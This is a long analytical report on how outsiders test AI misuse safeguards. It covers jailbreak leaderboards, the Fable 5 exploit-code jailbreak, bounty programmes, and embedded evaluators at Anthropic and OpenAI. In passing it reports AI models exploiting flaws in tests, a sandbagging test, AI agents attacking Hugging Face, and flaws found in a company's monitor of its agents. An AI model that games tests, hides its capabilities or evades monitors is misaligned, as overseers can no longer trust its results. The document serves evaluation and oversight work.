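FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, with the leaderboard. The standard defines a set of readily accessible attacks and requires that none of them reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several of their competitors already use. Timm and colleagues present it as a one-sided test, in which failing shows that a model lacks state-of-the-art security but passing doesn't show that it is secure.

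A successful attack proves more than an unsuccessful one. A government could therefore reasonably refuse to buy a model that fails this limited test, as FAR.AI suggests, but it shouldn't treat a pass as proof that the model is safe. Developers will also train against the published attacks, as FAR.AI wants them to, so later passes will be weaker evidence of safety.

The standard has no limit on false refusals, and the leaderboard uses only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. This matters for Fable 5's clean biology result, because FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, when Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology queries. Anthropic loosened those safeguards in August, so the result comes from a much less selective filter than the one users have had since.

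Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces an index that measures both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones about the same subjects. The benchmarking firm draws on four public evaluations and one of its own, and gives more weight to refusals. A combined score is convenient for choosing a model, but it can hide a trade-off. With a hypothetical weight of 70% on refusals, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 90. A model that refuses 99% and answers 69% also scores 90. The difference would matter a great deal to a buyer who runs a biology laboratory, because the second model would probably answer fewer of the laboratory's harmless requests.

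Developers have since released newer models, and FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as more come out. Other rankings suggest that the order can change quickly. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own index. A later ranking in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts another xAI model, Grok 4.7 High, third. xAI may have improved its safeguards considerably, but F5 uses a different test from FAR.AI's, so its ranking doesn't show that the weaknesses FAR.AI found are gone.

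Attackers can also choose from many more models than these four. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that attacks on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for its predecessor worked on it without changes. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the harmful requests for the leaderboard. A strong safeguard on one model protects the public less if attackers can use an equally capable model with a weak one.

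### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models and is more up to date. Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports how likely a model's safeguards are to break within one attempt, with separate figures for chemical and biological weapons. The attacks include both single messages and longer conversations. Each of the two benchmarks covers 54 models, and the newest results are from 17 and 18 November 2026:

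| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks for an earlier OpenAI model, because Gray Swan counts any break, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most requests in a domain. A rate of 2.9% could mean that a few attacks work every time or that many work occasionally. The first is much more dangerous, because people can share an attack that always works. Gray Swan's average can be the same in both cases, and FAR.AI's count leaves out the second, so using both measures would describe a safeguard much better than using either alone.

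Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the results harder to reproduce, because another laboratory can't run the same prompts, check the grading or find out whether a few odd items caused a high score. Anyone can inspect the public evaluations in Artificial Analysis' index, but developers can train on them. As a compromise, Gray Swan could give a second laboratory a random sample of its items in confidence, along with the models' answers, and publish how often the two agree on the grades.

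The company gathers new attacks through public contests with cash prizes, in which participants don't know which models they are attacking. In the contest of 16–27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model in 157,308 of them (2.8%). GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3%, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

Gray Swan counts every message a participant sends as an attempt. An attack that always works but takes five messages therefore has a break rate of one in five, or 20%. A break rate per message can thus make a safeguard look stronger than a rate per conversation would. Comparisons between models in the same contest are still useful if participants spread their effort fairly evenly over the models.

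### Who pays the testers

None of these organisations is completely disinterested. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, its account of its own work, reports that it worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve the model's safeguards. It also announces more than $30 million in new funding. FAR.AI had therefore helped one of the two developers whose models later held against its attacks. OpenAI's model may have held because the help worked, because FAR.AI's attacks resemble ones OpenAI had already learned to stop, or for some other reason. The result isn't evidence of favouritism, since Anthropic's model did equally well.

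Gray Swan has a more direct commercial interest. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it advertises private red-teaming and comparisons of safeguard configurations to the developers whose models it ranks publicly. It has also run a prize contest with the UK AI Security Institute and is a partner in Artificial Analysis' project. The tracker has an independence policy, but readers would also benefit from knowing which ranked developers are customers and how much they pay.

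Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, and had support from other companies. Some of these partners develop models. The partners also identified which harms concerned them most, so they had some influence on what the index measures. Security companies such as F5 have the opposite incentive, because alarming results may help to sell protection. Readers can guard against both biases by checking whether testers with different customers rank the models similarly. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI and F5 agreed on the best and worst of the four models.

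### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 a single jailbreak report led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released it on 9 June with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 was available only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

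The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. It couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. After Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

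Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The government evidently took it more seriously. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to the problem. Anthropic named the models it used for comparison, so anyone with Amazon's prompts could check most of its defence fairly cheaply.

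The evidence for the repair is harder to check. Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the specific technique "in over 99% of cases", but gave no figure for the accompanying rise in false refusals. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the 99% figure and attributes it to Anthropic, so it does not independently confirm the result.

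Anthropic reported praise from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the praise covers both the version Amazon got past and its replacement, so it doesn't show how much the repair helped. The public may never see the US centre's own account. The Center for AI Safety mentions reports that earlier that month officials had told the US centre to stop publishing its model evaluations.

To check the 99%, an outsider would need:

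- the prompts Amazon used, or enough detail to reproduce the technique, supplied in confidence
- the number of attempts behind the percentage
- the rule for deciding whether a request was blocked
- the exact version and threshold of the classifier, and whether the test used the API, the chat page or the coding tool
- the old classifier's result on the same prompts
- permission to try close variants of the technique after seeing which prompts fail
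- a sample of ordinary coding requests to run through both classifiers

A block rate measured from fewer attempts is less certain. If 1 of 200 attempts got through, Anthropic could truthfully report a block rate of 99.5%, but the 95% lower bound on the true block rate would be about 97.6%. With one failure, it would take about 475 attempts to show with 95% confidence that the block rate is above 99%.

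The rule for counting blocks matters even more in this case, because Anthropic sends requests that the classifier stops to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. A user whose request counts as blocked might still get much the same answer, unless Opus 4.8 or its own safeguards refuse. That answer would be a failure if the aim is to stop people from getting this kind of help at all, but not if the aim is only to withhold abilities that Fable 5 alone has, so the 99% can't be interpreted without a definition of failure.

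Outsiders need no help to estimate the false refusal rate after the repair. Fable 5 notifies users when it redirects a request, so a tester could send routine coding tasks and count the notices. Calculating how much the repair increased the rate would also require results from the old classifier, which was publicly available only from 9 to 12 June.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after the model's return, so the clean result in the cyber domain applies to the repaired system. This result is useful independent evidence, but it doesn't confirm the 99% figure, because FAR.AI used its own pool of attacks and didn't set out to reproduce Amazon's technique.

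### Grading a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was, and the industry had no common way to settle the question. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores low if | A jailbreak scores high if |
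|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It speeds up even experts considerably |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many different tasks |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely available online |

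By November the work had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Forum has proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the scale security specialists use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft.

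Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. Outsiders can test this criterion better than the others because they can give the same task to public models, but they need to agree on which models to compare and on a date. As weaker models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower, even though it is just as useful to an attacker. Its discoverability score will rise if somebody publishes a technique that had been secret. Because these scores change over time, each rating should carry a date and expire.

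Developers also have an interest in low scores, and agreeing on a scale doesn't settle who should apply it. Two independent raters could score each finding before seeing the developer's score, and the developer could publish all three scores. Large differences would show which criteria are too vague.

A severity scale rates known jailbreaks. It doesn't measure how often a safeguard fails, because ten minor findings could come from a strong safeguard under heavy attack or from a weak one that few people have examined. It would still make failure counts more informative. If a developer kept a public list of jailbreaks, outsiders could check a claim such as "three severe jailbreaks in six months, each fixed within two days." Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes immediately after confirming the most severe kind of jailbreak, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting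 channels around the clock. The time from report to fix would show whether it keeps that promise.

### Bounties and protection for testers

Anthropic released the repaired model along with a new programme that lets security researchers report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports of flaws. Such programmes improve security by giving outsiders a reason to tell the developer before they tell anyone else. But the number of valid reports is a weak measurement unless the developer also publishes how many people took part, roughly how long they spent, what reward they could expect and which attacks were out of scope.

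The size of an unclaimed reward can provide some evidence of how much effort a jailbreak takes. If a developer offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it for a year, probably few participants could find one for much less than $50,000 worth of effort. But the inference fails if skilled people never heard of the offer, distrusted the terms or had a better use for the jailbreak. Gray Swan's contests are easier to interpret because the company publishes the number of participants, attempts and breaks.

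People who test without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued, since terms of use often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action by the developer if they test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, and an independent body could help decide who qualifies.

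The legal protection weakens a developer's safeguards only slightly, because criminals attack without permission anyway. The technical protection weakens them more, because it exempts testers from bans. Vetting testers reduces the risk of misuse but excludes some of the amateurs who find unusual jailbreaks. A company's promise can't bind a public prosecutor, so full protection would need legislation. The main benefit for measurement would be a less biased record. If testers fear the consequences of publishing, the public may see mostly the results that developers like.

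### Interpreting a clean result

When a public test finds no breaks, the tester usually can't tell which layer stopped the attacks. FAR.AI's results are for each complete system. Timm and colleagues think, plausibly, that the best safeguards come from more than a year of work on layered defences, but their experiment didn't separate the layers' effects. If one classifier stopped all the attacks in the Fable 5 test, a single leak or software fault could remove most of the protection. Anthropic's notices and refusal codes would let testers sort its blocked requests by layer. Artificial Analysis already distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model, and other public testers could do the same wherever a developer makes the difference visible.

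A clean result also applies only to the configuration tested. FAR.AI sent its attacks through the API as chat messages, some with scripted follow-ups, and didn't let the models use tools or work as agents, so Fable 5 could behave quite differently in a coding tool. Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. Its open-weight results fairly represent what a motivated attacker can do with a downloaded model, but they may be a poor guide to a company's product that adds filters to the same model.

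Where safeguards depend on an account's history, the tester's own behaviour may also change the configuration. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in total, so it may have faced stronger safeguards than a criminal with a new account would.

When a model passes an attack test, the hardest explanation to rule out is that the attacker was weak. In Gray Swan's November contest, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) broke any model. A developer who hired one of the others would have seen no successful attacks on models that hundreds of people could break. Results also depend on the type of attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Cisco, which sells security products, reported success rates of about 2% to 65% with single messages and about 8%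 to 88% with conversations. The two tests also ranked the models differently, so a buyer couldn't estimate the conversation results by adding a fixed margin to the single-message results.

This objection applies less to FAR.AI's clean results, because the same attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hundreds of times. Those two models work much like a positive control in chemistry, a sample known to contain the substance being tested for, which confirms that the test can detect it. Public testers who report that a safeguard held should always include a model that the same attacks can break. Such a control shows that the attacks can work, but not that they are strong enough to break a better-defended system. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, and Davies's team at the UK institute had broken every frontier model it tested.

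## Reports from evaluators working with AI companies

Evaluators who work with a developer can often find out which layer of safeguards stopped an attack, which public testers usually can't. In return, they accept limits on what they examine and publish, so their reports may be based on much better evidence than readers see.

### What government testers asked for

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute asked developers for safeguards it could switch off, models without refusal training, and permission to fine-tune their models. It wanted this access to measure dangerous abilities as well as safeguards.

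The AI Security Institute also described three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including the report. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work, which can include developing new attacks. The most serious cases get several weeks of expert red-teaming. The institute recognised that if a quick test missed a problem, the thorough test that would have found it might not be run. This seems quite likely with safeguards, because a filter can stop every automated attack and still fail against a patient expert. At the time, the institute considered the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

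Developers later granted much of what it had asked for. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic had given the government testers versions of its models with and without safeguards, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores during the tests. The testers found several weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single attack. OpenAI had shared unreleased safeguard prototypes, models that don't refuse, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, some of which led to engineering fixes or new training for classifiers. The US center found two security flaws in ChatGPT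 Agent. An attack that used them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

These accounts are fairly direct evidence that explaining a safeguard to testers in confidence can make it stronger. They don't show how much stronger, because neither company published attack success rates from before and after the fixes. They also come from the companies themselves, and they don't compare the government testers with an equally skilled team that lacked the private details, which might have found some of the flaws anyway.

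OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that expert red-teamers at the British institute later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which produced forbidden cybersecurity help on the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A developer could guard especially well against requests it supplies itself, so failing to find a jailbreak would have been weak evidence that the safeguards work, while finding one is strong evidence that they can be broken.

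The playbook recommends that reports on safeguards state the attack or behaviour tested, the safeguard configuration, the attack strategy, the tools and the effort allowed. This covers most of what a testable claim needs, though not a pass mark or a false refusal rate. OpenAI also gives two examples of how much a bare score can hide:

- METR's first estimate was that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without these the estimate fell to about 6 hours.
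- Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might stop its release. It answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test.

Both examples concern what models can or will do, not whether a safeguard works. But a safeguard tester who receives only a count of blocked requests could be misled in similar ways.

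### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them. For a pilot in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the February 2026 report. It draws on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic cut from the public one. A reviewer with this access can catch bad arguments, or unpublished passages that contradict public ones, but has to trust many of the company's measurements.

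Two later reviews show that a company's formal rights can be a poor guide to how much it removes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

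The difference probably comes from what the reviewers had seen. Jurkovic and colleagues had one document and called their review relatively lightweight. The acceleration assessment drew on scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, which competitors would want. Deeper access may therefore lead to a better-informed conclusion supported by less public evidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

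In the summer of 2026, news that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, increased pressure for closer outside scrutiny. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also appear while a company is using a model internally, and depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter, METR's president, told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

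In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's access had begun. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire (a company that studies the models' internal workings).

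Some details of the Anthropic arrangement come from the press. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the equipment and workspace, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses the lack of a veto. Transluce gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work it has agreed with the other organisations.

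| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of the company's models and practices | Six people with employee-like access, company equipment and workspace | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
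| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | Independent publication; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Editorial control, but OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
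| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Embedded researchers who analyse the models' internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that the company still has to fix. But if the safeguard changes often, the result may be out of date by the time it appears.

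None of the four assessors at OpenAI will measure how well its safeguards stop customers from getting help with a weapon. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they deal mainly with loss of control, the danger that AI systems act against their developers' intentions. METR's recent reviews at Anthropic also concern misalignment and AI-driven research. Anthropic works with SecureBio, which has the expertise to test biological safeguards, and with the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives both less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR. The evaluators with the most access are therefore not currently producing the failure rates that a customer or regulator would need to judge a biology classifier.

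METR came closest to measuring a safeguard when it tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a pilot exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Finding them is useful to OpenAI, but a count of flaws doesn't measure how much the monitor misses.

A follow-up could measure this directly. Suppose METR plants 200 harmful actions among 10,000 records of ordinary work, and the monitor flags 170 of the harmful actions and 300 of the ordinary records. The miss rate is 30 ÷ 200 = 15%, and the false alarm rate is 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3%. METR could publish both rates without describing any planted action, but the result would still depend on how closely the planted actions resembled real harmful ones.

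### Less access than an employee has

Critics object that OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Even Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

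OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce agrees with the critics on the main point, describing its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz reasonably welcomes the pilots as voluntary work with credible organisations but says they don't fulfil Altman's pledge.

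Conversations with staff could matter more than they seem to when evaluators assess a safeguard. An engineer might mention that a filter doesn't run on one product, or that it was off for a week in June. A tester who sends prompts to the main product would never discover either gap. But the engineer may not mention them if a manager has to approve the conversation.

Information from such conversations is also hard to publish. Apollo Research can use it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumors, but it lets OpenAI withhold an embarrassing fact by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

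Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency". Transluce has a similar right and will report which extra access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. These rights seem to place little burden on the developer and to be valuable to everyone else. If two evaluators found no serious weakness, but one received everything it asked for and the other had eight of ten requests refused, their reports would look equally reassuring without the list of refusals.

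Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. If the model deceives people more often than the released ones do, the public won't learn this from Transluce's report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. Whether that is enough depends on whether the committee will act on a problem it can't discuss publicly.

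### A claim with and without its redactions

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public version and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the two versions word one claim. The claim is about the speed of research rather than a safeguard, but it is a good example of how redaction can affect the reporting of a number near a threshold.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions can be accurate, but only the private one shows how close the estimate was to two. METR suggested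 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this possibility.

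METR's own assessment in November left outsiders in much the same position. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the supporting evidence looked like this:

| Evidence | Result | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | The method, but not the internal scores for unreleased models |
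| The same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Whether the assumptions seem sensible |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though neither 1.3 nor 3 would have been a surprise | Very little, because it also depends on redacted evidence |

METR could choose its own methods and conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

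A safeguard claim could have the same problem. Suppose a developer promises that fewer than 5% of attacks succeed, and its private test finds 39 successes in 800 attempts, or 4.9%. It publicly reports a rate "below 5%", which is true of the test. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.6%, so the real rate could easily be above the limit. If the developer redacts the counts, outsiders can't see this. There would be little reason to redact them, because they reveal nothing about how the safeguard works, give an attacker almost no help, and don't let a competitor copy the classifier.

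Another remedy would be confidential disclosure to an official body, which a British parliamentary committee has requested. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote to Anthropic on 4 December, just after the company had declined to share the unredacted assessment. Anthropic had said that publicly disclosing commercially sensitive material could speed up other developers. Byrne replied that this was a reason not to publish the material, but that the committee would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The argument seems right, although the committee would need secure storage and members who can interpret the evidence. If Anthropic refuses again, even a national parliament will be unable to see the main evidence behind a report produced through voluntary access.

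### Why companies want limits

Anthropic says it withholds some safety information from the public because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Commercial concerns seem to have dominated the negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence only weeks earlier.

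The companies also feared that embedded evaluators might take secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would reduce leaks, but it would limit where the few experienced evaluators could work and prevent anyone from comparing two companies' safeguards from the inside. Observation could do more harm if it discourages employees from speaking freely or shows the company which attacks the evaluators plan to try.

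Developers have some reason to fear leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so a developer can fairly demand good security before sharing anything.

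However, the case for secrecy is stronger for some evaluations than for others. Reuters quotes a concern that a company's crucial trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The overlap is nearly complete when an evaluator studies how quickly a company is improving its models, because the evidence is training results. It is much smaller for a misuse safeguard, where the evaluator needs the configuration, the number of attacks and the number that succeeded. METR's experience with redactions at Anthropic may therefore make independent measurement of misuse safeguards look harder than it would be.

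### Independence

Before OpenAI announced its assessors, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Several of them run or work for evaluation organisations, so they would gain from better terms, but they also know from experience which terms cause trouble. Because Transluce has published its agreement with OpenAI in some detail, readers can compare it with the letter's five conditions:

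| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control | Transluce controls its report and takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends |
| Companies embed several organisations with different expertise | OpenAI has chosen four |
| Evaluators publish findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions for a few specified reasons | OpenAI may request redaction of any non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay secret |
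| Evaluators have protection from retaliation | The announcement mentions none |
| Evaluators get the access of senior staff who do comparable work | OpenAI decides on each request, and the access isn't close to an employee's |

Transluce can communicate directly with a board committee, as the letter calls for, but the terms it accepted don't meet several of the letter's other conditions. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity two months earlier, in September. Accepting the terms isn't necessarily inconsistent with signing the letter, since Transluce calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. But it shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has when the company can choose another one.

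Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contractor's because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly rejected. Its work may still improve OpenAI's models a good deal, but there is too little information about the relationship to count it as a separate check on the company.

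Gyges (2026) also objects to METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges is surely right that this comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

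The objection about social ties is harder to assess. METR's published work is some evidence against it. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and told readers that most of the best evidence was missing, and a captured evaluator would probably have done neither. But the disagreement was mild, and outsiders can't tell how METR would behave if it found something that threatened a major release. Measurements that a second evaluator can repeat reduce the problem, because readers depend less on anyone's character.

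### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of all this access useful. EconoTimes reports a partial answer from Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face: evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The experiments with simulated auditors also suggest that access alone is not always enough, since deeper access helped a great deal with some tasks and hardly at all with others.

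Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Without a definite claim to test, even an evaluator with complete access can offer only a judgement, which readers must decide whether to trust.

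Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI goes some way towards meeting this objection because it starts from four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming don't provoke subversion.
- Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

These four are much better than a general assurance that the models are safe. The third is the most definite, since one confirmed attempt would refute it. The second still needs a limit on effort, because almost any claim that red-teaming finds nothing is true if the red team is weak enough. OpenAI doesn't include a number in any of them.

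The claims also depend on one another. Suppose Apollo examines 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of records containing an attempt is 0.1%. But if the reasoning behind an attempt is detectable only half the time, the bound doubles to 0.2%, which would allow for 10,000 attempts in five million records. If Apollo reported the sample size and the estimated detection rate alongside its conclusion, a reader could do this calculation without seeing any of OpenAI's records.

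Claims about misuse safeguards are easier to put in this form because testers can create attacks instead of searching for rare events. To check a developer's claim about its biology classifier, an embedded evaluator could confirm from internal records that the tested version is the deployed one, run a private set of attacks and harmless questions, and publish the four counts needed to calculate the two error rates. This would need far less access than METR has at Anthropic.

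## Prototypes that measure a safeguard without revealing it

Publishing the four counts behind a classifier's two error rates reveals little, but obtaining them usually exposes a secret. The evaluator reveals its questions if it runs the test on the company's servers, and the company loses control of a copy of its classifier if it hands one over, as vendors do when they send software containers to biometric laboratories. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside tests of proprietary AI have to protect both sides, and that current methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator. Several groups have built prototypes intended to improve this protection.

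### Four tools

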